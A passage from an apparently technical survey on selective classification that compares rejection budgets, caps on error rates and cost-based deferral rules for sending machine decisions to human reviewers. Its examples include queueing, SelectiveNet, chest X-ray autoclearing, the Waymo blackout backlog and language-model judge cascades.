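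Setting a penalty for deferrals instead would make the workload hard to predict. In Pietraszek's simulations, the penalty he chose for abstaining strongly affected how many cases the classifier skipped. If the insurer sets the penalty for a deferral at 20% of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier defers kinds H, I and J, or 300 claims. At 22%, it defers only I and J, which cuts the handlers' work by a third.

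Measuring $m$ is the hard part, because deferred claims are the doubtful ones, which may take longer than average. If a handler can decide 50 ordinary claims a day but only 40 doubtful ones, the budget is 24%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review submissions, avoids this problem by capping reviewers' hours instead of the number of cases, for instance at 100 hours a week.

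The classifier's mistakes can also use up reviewers' time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI output and later repairs the errors it missed. In their model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks and if checking plus expected repairs takes less time than doing the work by hand. For the insurer, suppose each wrong verdict comes back as a complaint that takes as long as two ordinary claims. At a 30% deferral rate, the handlers have 300 deferred claims and 35 complaints, equivalent to 370 claims. Deferring fewer claims saves time but produces more complaints. The total workload stays within the handlers' capacity of 300 claims only if the classifier defers at most about 162, so the actual limit on the deferral rate is about 16%, where selective error is above 8%.

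### Why a budget met on average can still overflow

Real rates fluctuate, unlike Pietraszek's constant ones. If claims arrive independently at an average of 1,000 a day and the classifier defers 30% of them, the daily number of deferrals averages 300 with a standard deviation of about 17. Handlers with capacity for exactly 300 fall behind on roughly half of all days. They can't work ahead on quiet days, because tomorrow's claims haven't arrived yet. So the backlog tends to grow even though capacity matches the average number of deferrals, and after 250 working days it would average about 200 claims.

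Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, for the average time a case waits before anyone starts on it:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+v}{2} \times S.$$

Here $S$ is the average handling time and $\rho$ is utilization, the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up. The variability $v$ is the variance of handling times divided by the square of their mean. The formula treats the whole team as a single worker, who in the insurer's case finishes a claim every 1.6 minutes of an eight-hour day. With $v = 1$, the waits are:

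| Deferral rate | Deferred claims a day | Utilization | $\rho/(1-\rho)$ | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 240 | 80% | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 27% | 270 | 90% | 9 | 14 minutes |
| 28.5% | 285 | 95% | 19 | 30 minutes |
| 29.7% | 297 | 99% | 99 | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| 30% | 300 | 100% | – | grows without limit |

The ratio $m/c$ is therefore a ceiling, and a sensible budget stays below it. Leaving some slack raises selective error only modestly here, from 5% to about 5.7% when the insurer defers 27% of claims instead of 30%. If handling times vary more, the insurer needs more slack, since $v = 3$ doubles every wait in the table.

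Spare capacity that covers ordinary fluctuations is not enough for a surge. If a storm brings 2,000 claims in one day, a classifier that defers 27% of them sends 540 to the handlers, who can decide 300 that day. The remaining 240 take eight normal days to clear, because the team has spare capacity for only 30 claims a day.

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this kind of surge on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the surge began at about 5 p.m. It suspended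 the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all were at dark signals. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that at least three cars had hindered emergency services, and that one of them had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but the outage caused many cars to send requests at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer. This lets it lower the deferral rate when requests threaten to overwhelm the operators. At the hearing, the company declined to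 give the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't work out how many requests its operators could have handled.

### Choosing from a batch or from a stream

An insurer that can wait until evening has an easier problem, because it can rank the day's claims and give the 300 with the lowest scores to the handlers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) studies this kind of selection for answers from a language model, picking the $M$ lowest-scoring of $N$ answers and breaking ties at random. The number of reviews is exact and, as with a threshold, only the order of the scores matters. The same method can ration computing time, for example by having the system answer only the selected questions several more times and take a majority vote on each.

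When claims arrive one at a time, the insurer must decide whether to defer each one before seeing the rest of that day's claims. It sets the threshold using past claims, so the number of deferrals varies from day to day.

However, sending exactly the same number of cases to humans every day can lead to more mistakes. Suppose Monday brings 250 claims of kinds H to J and Tuesday brings 350. With a fixed threshold, the handlers review these 600 claims over the two days. With a daily quota of 300, they also review 50 claims of kind G on Monday, while the classifier answers 50 of kind H on Tuesday. The number of reviews is the same, but the insurer expects five more mistakes, because kind H has a conditional error of 21% and kind G only 11%. The quota avoids a queue, but it also prevents the handlers from moving work to a quieter day.

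*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) offers a compromise for streams. Its method gives each worker, human or machine, a target share of the cases and a running counter. If the handlers' share is 30%, their counter rises by 0.7 whenever they get a case and falls by 0.3 whenever they don't, but never below zero. For each new case, the system estimates each worker's chance of being right, subtracts a multiple of that worker's counter, and assigns the case to the worker with the highest result. Handlers who have recently had more than their share therefore get only cases where they are much more likely than the machine to be right. The amount subtracted approximates a penalty for using a worker's capacity. If the handlers were always right, the difference between their penalty and the machine's would be the threshold $t$ on conditional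 error from the previous section.

Wu and colleagues divided 2,000 medical images between two classifiers trained on data from different hospitals. Their method had a lower error rate than random assignment at every split they tried. With an even split, its error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an idealized benchmark that had already learned from all the test cases and had no capacity limits. On a set of bank records, assigning cases in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one by one. Medium-sized batches gave the lowest error rate because very small ones made it hard to enforce the intended split and very large ones delayed learning.

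In content moderation, a stream of posts feeds a queue for human review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice as setting two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness, one for removing it and one for sending it to a reviewer. The paper adds congestion in the review system to the theory of learning to defer. Congestion makes posts wait longer for review and delays the verdicts from which the classifier learns.

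Saketos and colleagues then derived the best deferral rule for a given queue length. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for each deferral and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The best policy still defers when the chance of error exceeds a threshold, but the threshold rises as the queue gets longer. If experts always answered at once, the threshold would be 25%. In the main experiments, the experts could finish a question in only 35% of rounds, and the threshold was never below 30.6%, even with an empty queue.

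The experiments tested a learning version of this rule on two sets of math problems and one of medical questions. Language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was the confidence score. When experts took time to respond, the rule generally beat rules that ignored the queue by a wide margin. When every expert answer arrived before the next question, ignoring the queue did no harm. The setup assumes experts are always right, so these results concern only congestion.

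### SelectiveNet: training for one coverage level

If staffing fixes coverage in advance, it might pay to train a classifier for that coverage alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, tried this with a neural network that has three output layers, or heads, on a shared body. The prediction head gives the answer, and the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to use it. For a target coverage $c$, these two heads are trained on

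$$\hat R + \lambda\,\big[\max(0,\; c - \hat\phi)\big]^2,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on the selected training cases, $\hat\phi$ is the coverage in training, and $\lambda = 32$. The penalty is zero at or above the target and grows with the square of any shortfall. At 70% coverage with a target of 75%, for example, it is $32 \times 0.05^2 = 0.08$.

The third, auxiliary head is trained to classify every training case, and its loss counts for half of the total loss. Without it, the network would fit an easy subset of cases before it had learned useful features, and would tend to settle on the wrong one. Operators discard this head after training.

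Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with an ordinary network that abstains when its highest class probability, known as the softmax response, is low. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, both had an error of 6.79% when they answered every image. The middle columns below give their selective errors after the coverage was corrected to match the target. The last two give the coverage on test images before that correction.

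| Target coverage | SelectiveNet error | Softmax error | SelectiveNet coverage, uncorrected | Softmax coverage, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 90.99% | 82.30% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 87.74% | 76.41% |
| 85% | 1.43% | 1.78% | 85.34% | 72.05% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 82.63% | 68.01% |
| 75% | 0.48% | 0.63% | 80.17% | 64.16% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 77.34% | 60.19% |

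With a target of answering 75% of images, SelectiveNet answered 80.17% of the test images. This miss is harmless for a review team because it only leaves reviewers idle. The softmax network, whose threshold came from the training images, answered only 64.16%, so it would have sent reviewers 36% of cases when they had time for 25%. SelectiveNet also deferred too many images when its target was 95%, sending on 9% instead of the intended 5%.

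To correct the coverage, the operator runs the network on a fresh sample of inputs and, for a target of 75%, sets the threshold so that a quarter of them score below it. This requires no labels, because coverage depends only on the scores. Shekhar and colleagues also set their abstention region with unlabeled data. The operator can't set a threshold for an error limit in the same way without labels.

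The same correction lets an operator change the budget later without retraining. A SelectiveNet trained for 80% coverage and moved to 90% had an error of 2.40%, about the same as one trained for 90%. Larger moves could raise the error. A network trained for 90% and moved to 70% had an error of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%.

Later tests did not uphold SelectiveNet's advantage. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, and the plain softmax response and its average over several networks had the lowest average errors. At each coverage level, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best, so the benchmark shows that specialized training brings no dependable gain, but not that SelectiveNet is bad. On seven datasets where one class was rare, however, SelectiveNet at 70% coverage kept the smallest share of rare cases of any method.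 At that rate, a class that made up 10% of all cases would make up less than 4% of those SelectiveNet answered.

On the benchmark's two-class problems, methods met or exceeded their target coverage only 40% to 57% of the time, even after calibration on held-out data. Most shortfalls were small, and a later section gives bounds on them, but they are another reason to set the budget somewhat below capacity.

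### A cap on automation

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, a machine that screens Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer, for primary screening, but capped its coverage. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, the machine was more accurate overall than standard practice at the time in a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Even so, it may clear at most 25% of successfully processed slides without human review, and it must select at least 15% for a second manual review. A later FDA supplement, reproduced on PubAnnotation, kept both limits when it extended the approval to another type of slide.

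The first limit is a cap, $\phi \le 0.25$, whereas a rejection budget requires $\phi \ge c$. The cap doesn't protect staff from overload, since people must read at least three quarters of the slides however busy they are. It also can't be the only constraint when minimizing error, because a machine that cleared no slides would satisfy it. A laboratory that wants to save labor will clear as many slides as the cap allows.

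The cap limits the damage if the machine's error rate is higher than expected. If 2% of the cleared slides were wrong, those errors would make up at most 0.5% of all slides, and even a complete failure could affect only a quarter of them.

An operator can face both kinds of limit at once, and they can conflict. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 slides a day and its staff can read 700. The machine then has to clear at least 300, but its approval allows it to clear at most 250. The laboratory has to hire more people or turn slides away.

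In a newer cervical screening system, the software doesn't clear any slides on its own. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* describes how the software selects images of suspicious cells, which a specialist examines along with an image of the whole slide before making the diagnosis.

### The objection that error is left to float

A fixed deferral rate doesn't limit mistakes. Suppose the insurer's 300 easiest claims, kinds A to C, disappear one day and 100 extra claims each of kinds H, I and J arrive instead. The classifier still defers the worst 300 claims, so the handlers are as busy as before. But 108 of its 700 answers are now wrong, which raises selective error from 5% to 15.4%. Nobody could detect this from the deferral count. Chatrath and colleagues add that a deferral rate isn't enough to judge whether a system is acceptable, because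 it doesn't account for what happens to the deferred cases.

Supporters of the budget can reply that limiting errors doesn't increase the number of reviewers. On the insurer's bad day, a 5% cap on selective error would allow the classifier to answer only the 100 claims of kind D. The other 900 would go to a team that can handle 300. The classifier would meet the cap, but 600 people would still be waiting for a decision that evening. Review quality may suffer too, since in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, when review is congested, it is rational for reviewers to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each.

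An operator can also look at the error rate before choosing the review budget. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if reviews go to the cases with the largest expected savings, each additional review saves no more than the one before. On an ordinary day, the insurer's first 100 reviews remove 40 machine errors, the next 100 remove 34, and the next three batches of 100 remove 21, 11 and 9. If a 5% error rate is too high, the insurer knows that two more handlers would bring it down to 4%. The paper's policy also treats the budget as a maximum, leaving reviewers idle when a review would cost more than it saves.

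If both the error rate and the workload are too high, the operator can reduce the number of incoming cases, as Waymo did when it suspended its service. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a more gradual approach, which imposes an extra cost per submission on submitters who exceed their allowance or whose submissions score above a limit. The identity checks used in this approach also have limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many people go through them.

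These replies are strongest when waiting does harm, as with a car stopped in an intersection, and when the operator keeps checking a sample of the machine's answers. Those checks have to come out of the same review budget. The replies are much weaker when a wrong answer is worse than a long delay.

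## The case for fixing the error rate of automated decisions

Google began reading house numbers from Street View photographs for its maps. A wrong number does much more harm than a missing one because it sends someone to the wrong building, whereas a missing number may be readable in another photograph of the building. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore proposed judging such a system by its coverage at a fixed accuracy. They chose 98% because people who transcribe these numbers are about that accurate.

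Their neural network read 91% of the numbers in Google's own images correctly, which wasn't good enough. Keeping only its more confident answers raised accuracy to 98% at 89% coverage, or 99% at 83% coverage. Paid transcribers could handle the rest. With the 99% target, people would have to transcribe 170,000 of every million images instead of 110,000, and about 9,500 fewer wrong numbers would reach the map. So the network would have misread roughly one in six of the extra 60,000 images.

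The choice of limit also determines who benefits when the classifier improves. Suppose a new model halves the insurer's conditional error on every kind of claim. With a 30% rejection budget, selective error falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the handlers still get 300 claims a day. With a 5% cap on selective error, the classifier can now answer kinds A to I, and the handlers get 100 claims a day. If the insurer already considers 5% acceptable, the cap uses the whole improvement to reduce the handlers' work. Goodfellow and colleagues planned to use improvements this way. Google could start with a partial map and fill it in as its models got better.

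A regulator or customer can also set an error limit without knowing how many handlers the insurer employs. To check that the machine stays within the limit, experts have to re-examine a random sample of its answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of this kind for X-rays that software reports alone. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the X-ray.

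### Where error targets come from

Matching human accuracy isn't enough if the machine's mistakes are more serious. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives the rate of critical misses as 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists. Plesner thought this was probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation, and concluded that an AI that files normal reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist, meaning that it flags a larger share of abnormal films. The radiologists' sensitivity was 87.2%. Wright reports in *AI Tool Helps Identify Unremarkable Chest X-Rays* that at a sensitivity of 95.4%, the AI did at least as well as the radiologists on critical misses.

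A profession may already have a standard. Nash and colleagues want any tool that reports X-rays without a human to meet at least the standard that the Royal College of Radiologists expects of people who report them. But in the UK, the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off on every report, which in effect caps the coverage of autonomous reporting at zero, whatever the error rate. Elsewhere in Europe, Oxipit already has a certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that Vara obtained one for normal breast-screening exams in September 2026, valid in 32 countries.

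Where no standard sets a limit, the customer can choose one. Pietraszek had this in mind for medical tests, where the user would set the highest acceptable misclassification cost and want as few abstentions as possible. A software supplier could promise to meet such a limit in a contract, as long as the contract specified the type of error and the mix of cases the limit applies to.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

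Software that clears X-rays either reports a film as normal or leaves it to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues set their AI to three levels of sensitivity and measured what share of unremarkable films it could clear. The share was 52.7% at a sensitivity of 98%, 47.1% at 99% and 24.5% at 99.9%, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

Fixing sensitivity limits the share of abnormal films that the machine clears, whereas capping selective error limits the share of cleared films that are abnormal. The table below converts one into the other for 1,000 films, assuming 400 are unremarkable. That assumption roughly fits Plesner's statement, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), that the AI could have reported more than 20% of all films in the study.

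| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 211 | 12 | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| 99% | 188 | 6 | 19.4% | 3.1% |
| 99.9% | 98 | 0.6 | 9.9% | 0.6% |

Going from 98% to 99% prevents six misses and gives radiologists 28 more films to read, or about five for each miss prevented. Going from 99% to 99.9% prevents another 5.4 misses and adds about 18 films for each one.

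Selective error also depends heavily on how common abnormal films are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this kind of software. In a Danish hospital study where 72% of films were abnormal, the AI had a sensitivity of 99.1%, and ten of the 130 films it cleared (7.7%) were abnormal. In a Korean health-screening study where only 11% of films were abnormal, sensitivity was lower, at 97.2%, but only 18 of the 2,526 films the AI cleared (0.7%) were abnormal.

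The review includes one large study under real working conditions, which Vasilev's own group ran in Moscow. The AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 films and left the rest to radiologists. It missed 290 abnormal films, less than 0.1% of those it cleared. The reported sensitivity of 99.9% is less reliable than the number of misses, because the review appears to have counted every film left to radiologists as abnormal. It lists 45% of the Moscow films as abnormal, with no false alarms, but says that typically 1% to 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal. If 5% of the Moscow films were really abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.0%.

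A vendor's default setting may be much looser than a hospital would want. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp and colleagues tested two settings on 1,670 films from two Dutch hospitals. At a conservative setting, the AI marked 314 films as normal, and 60 of those were not normal by the study's reference standard. At the vendor's default setting, it marked 753 as normal, and 311 of those were not. The default would have reduced the total workload by 36.2% instead of 15.1%, but more than half of the additional films it marked as normal were not. Some of the findings may have been minor, and Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray.

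### Judging only when people would agree

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) counted a verdict as an error if people preferred the other answer, and let the user set a minimum rate of agreement with people. To measure a judge's confidence, they prompted it up to five times, each time with different examples of human choices, and averaged the probabilities it gave. A cheap model judged each comparison first. If its confidence was below a threshold, the comparison went to a stronger model, and if even the strongest model's confidence was too low, the comparison was left unjudged. They set the thresholds using 500 comparisons that people had already labeled.

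On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade of models judged 63.2% of comparisons and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90%, the cascade judged 55.7% of comparisons. In both experiments, it met the target in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the method's 90% guarantee.

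These judges are now several generations old, but the experiments show how a buyer can use an error target to compare models. With a target of 80% agreement with people, a cascade that included GPT-4 judged 77.6% of comparisons. A cheaper cascade without GPT-4 judged 68.3%, at about 60% of the cost. Both agreed with people just over 80% of the time, so the more expensive cascade's only advantage was that it judged more comparisons.

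Human annotators could take over the comparisons that the cascade leaves unjudged, but they might not settle them. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each comparison, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority where the cascade had abstained, compared with 90.2% where it had judged.

### One region for each answer

To reach error rates far below an ordinary classifier's, Gangrade and colleagues dispensed with a separate rule for abstaining. Instead, for each of the $K$ possible answers, they looked for a region $S_k$ of inputs that should get answer $k$. The classifier abstains on any input outside all the regions. The problem is then

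$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_K}\ \sum_k \Pr[X\in S_k] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \Pr[X\in S_k,\ Y\neq k]\le \varepsilon,$$

with the further condition that no two regions overlap. The limit $\varepsilon$ is a cap on joint error.

The ban on overlaps makes the problem hard, because a larger region for one answer can leave less room for the others. Gangrade and colleagues dropped the ban, which let them divide $\varepsilon$ into an allowance for each answer and look for the largest region $T_k$ that stays within its allowance. They call each task one-sided prediction. For the answer "cat", for example, the only mistakes that count are other animals inside the "cat" region. The X-ray software described above resembles a one-sided predictor, since it only needs a region for "normal".

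The resulting regions may overlap, so the method assigns each input in an overlap to just one of them. This can't break the error limit $\varepsilon$, because removing inputs from a region never adds mistakes, but it can reduce coverage. When overlaps are allowed, the regions' total size is at least the best coverage possible without them. An input in $N$ regions counts $N$ times in that total but only once in the final coverage, so the loss is $N-1$. Since the input has only one right answer, at least $N-1$ of those regions give it a wrong answer, and each of these mistakes already counts toward $\varepsilon$. The total loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. The formal proof by Gangrade and colleagues also counts the region that keeps the input, which gives a bound of $2\varepsilon$. That is one percentage point of coverage with a 0.5% limit but 20 points with a 10% limit, so the guarantee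 is useful mainly for small limits.

They trained one network with an output for each answer and penalized false positives. They tried 30 penalty settings with 100 thresholds and, among the combinations that met the error limit on held-out images, chose the one with the highest coverage. The table shows coverage on test images. Deep Gamblers is a network with an extra output for abstaining.

| Images | Limit on joint error | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
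|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| House-number digits | 2% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| House-number digits | 1% | 90.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| House-number digits | 0.5% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 2% | 90.5% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
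| Cats and dogs | 1% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 78.0% | 81.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

At the 0.5% limit, the share of images that one-sided prediction answered was over four percentage points higher than the best alternative's on CIFAR-10 and the cat-and-dog images, but less than one point higher on the digits. The limit applies to joint error, so selective error, which counts only the answered images, is higher, at about 0.8% for CIFAR-10 in the strictest setting. The overlaps never exceeded 0.09% of images, far below the bound.

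On CIFAR-10 and the cat-and-dog images, the classifier also kept deferring every image it had deferred under a looser limit. This is convenient because tightening the limit would give reviewers additional cases without withdrawing any. But results on three image datasets are weak evidence for a general advantage, and the later benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues found no reliable gain from specialized training.

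### What an average can hide

Suppose the insurer's classifier decides 700 claims and gets 35 wrong, a selective error of 5%. It marks 600 claims "pay", 15 of them wrongly, and 100 "refuse", 20 of them wrongly. The system meets its 5% cap, yet one in five refusals is unjustified.

The insurer could set a separate 5% limit for each verdict, which would protect customers who receive a refusal but require deferring more of the refusals. It could also group claims by the right answer, as sensitivity does, and set one 5% limit for those that deserve payment and another for those that deserve refusal. The classifier refuses only 3.3% of the answered claims that deserve payment, which is within the limit, but pays 15.8% of those that deserve refusal. In this example, limits by the right answer would therefore mainly protect the insurer's money.

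Averages can also hide gaps between groups of people, and abstaining can widen those gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of images and text where ordinary training tends to produce a network that relies on a misleading clue. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the condition but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

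Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained little or nothing on four of them. When the task was to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy fell. On a language task, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues also found that the worst group did better under a hypothetical system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers as each network but chose them without regard to group.

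This happens because a threshold removes only low-confidence answers. Suppose a classifier answers 100 claims from one region. It is right with low confidence on 60, right with high confidence on 20, and wrong with high confidence on 20. Its accuracy is 80% if it answers everything, but 50% if it abstains on the 60 low-confidence claims.

As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues used group labels to train networks that were about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. But developers don't always know which group each training case belongs to.

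A newer method changes the thresholds instead of the model. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested small language models on science questions with an error limit of 10%. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's confidence. When they chose a single threshold on an equal mix of the three levels and tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using a separate threshold for each level eliminated these violations for both models.

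The full method of Salem and colleagues arranges groups in a tree, for instance with all questions at the top and the three levels of difficulty below. The system first checks a question against the threshold for its own group. If the question fails, the system tries the threshold for the broader group, which Salem and colleagues set using only questions that the narrower groups had left unanswered. They also made each threshold stricter so that all the groups would meet the limit at the same time with 95% confidence.

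On the original mix of questions, this method stayed within the 10% error limit in all 500 trials, whereas a single threshold exceeded it in 11% of trials for Qwen and 9% for Llama. But the method cut Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% and Llama's from 70% to 48%. Error rates were about 2%, so it deferred many more questions than the limit required. The groups also differ in how difficult the questions are, not in who is asking them. For X-rays, Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI had lower sensitivity for minority ethnic groups, and recommend monitoring each subgroup after deployment.

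### When the target leaves little to automate

A strict error target can make a system almost useless. Salem and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, and the models answered almost none of them at the 10% error limit. The researchers had to raise the limit to 30% to get a meaningful number of answers. In the claims table, a 1% cap on selective error limits the classifier to kinds A to C, which leaves 700 claims a day for people to handle.

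*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* gives an extreme example. If a classifier is right 99% of the time and the operator keeps only its single most confident answer, accuracy may be 100%, but nearly all the answers that people have to redo were already correct. The paper proposes limiting this waste by requiring that no more than about half of the rejected answers be correct, with some allowance for chance. This rule suits only operators who consider a deferral at least about half as bad as a mistake. The insurer would defer nothing under it, because even on kind J claims the classifier is right 60% of the time.

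Supporters of an error limit can reply that low coverage is the right outcome when the model isn't good enough. If a language model can answer too few questions with at least 90% accuracy to be useful, a looser limit would automate more decisions only by allowing more mistakes. Coverage can also rise later without changing the target, as Google expected with its maps.

This defense is weaker if the people who get the deferred cases do worse than the target. The radiologists in Plesner's study flagged 87.2% of abnormal films, so a hospital that requires its software to flag 99.9% of them sends many films to readers who miss more than that target allows. Those films may also have to wait. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Going by the figures in the X-ray table, a hospital that raises its target from 99% to 99.9%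 has to believe that preventing one miss is worth about 18 more readings.

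## The case for setting prices or comparing whole curves

A hospital that decides how many extra readings it would accept to prevent one miss has set a price, and it could have started from that price instead of a target. In Chow's cost model, the operator prices an error and a deferral, and the classifier abstains when the conditional error exceeds the deferral price divided by the error price. As proved earlier, the best rule has the same form as under either limit, but the prices now determine both coverage and error. Researchers who compare classifiers for unknown users often fix nothing and average over the whole risk–coverage curve.

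### Chow's rule in money

Suppose a wrong verdict costs the insurer $100 on average and a handler's review costs $15. The ratio is 15%, so the classifier answers kinds A to G and defers H to J. A claim of kind H has a 21% chance of a wrong verdict, which makes the expected cost of answering it $21, more than the price of a review. For kind G the expected cost is $11. If the handlers make no mistakes, the daily costs are:

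| Deferral rate | Wrong answers | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 130 | $13,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| 20% | 56 | $5,600 | $3,000 | $8,600 |
| 30% | 35 | $3,500 | $4,500 | $8,000 |
| 40% | 24 | $2,400 | $6,000 | $8,400 |
| 100% | 0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Setting prices also determines how the gains from a better classifier are split between fewer reviews and fewer errors. In the earlier example, a new model halved every conditional error. The 30% budget kept all 300 reviews, while the 5% cap cut them to 100. At these prices, the classifier takes over cases of kind H, where its error rate is now 10.5%, leaving 200 reviews and a selective error of 3.5%. The total cost is $5,800 a day, compared with $6,250 under the budget and $6,000 under the cap.

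On the insurer's bad day, when hard claims replaced easy ones, the price rule defers 600 claims and the day costs $12,200, compared with $15,300 under the budget and $14,000 under the cap. But the insurer's six handlers can decide only 300 claims a day. Beyond that, each extra review means overtime or a delayed customer, so $15 is no longer the right price for a review.

An error cap counts every mistake equally, whereas prices can differ from case to case. A $15 review is worthwhile for a claim with a 2% risk of a $1,000 mistake, but not for one with a 20% risk of a $50 mistake. Pietraszek worked out when deferral is worthwhile at all if the two kinds of mistake have different costs, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a deferral always costs the same. It must cost less than

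$$\frac{c_1 c_2}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

If wrongly paying a claim costs $300 and wrongly refusing one costs $100, the hardest claim to decide is one with a 75% probability of deserving payment. Paying it and refusing it both have an expected cost of $75, so $75 is the most that reviewing any claim can be worth.

### Estimating the price of a mistake

The insurer can work out the cost of a review from its payroll. The cost of a mistake is usually harder to find and may be in different units, as when a hospital weighs missed tumors against radiologists' hours. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives this as a reason to avoid the cost model. Pietraszek thought the model usable when the costs are given explicitly, but proposed limits for other cases because the deferral rate was so sensitive to the cost assigned to a deferral.

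Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, tried to estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis. They took an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and assumed that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and two thirds of lawsuits stem from a genuine error. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the price of an error is $333. They also give the price as about $1,000. If a review costs $25 and the cases carry the same risks as the insurer's claims, the classifier should answer 50% of them at the lower price and 30% at the higher. Both prices leave out harm to patients who never sue. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong instead of one in 100, the same calculation would give $67.

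A rough price may still be enough. Zellinger and Thomson advise trying a range of prices, because the best choice is often the same throughout the range. For the insurer, pricing a mistake anywhere from about $71 to $136 leads to the same 30% deferral rate. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests on difficult math questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, if delay didn't matter. When delay was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10.

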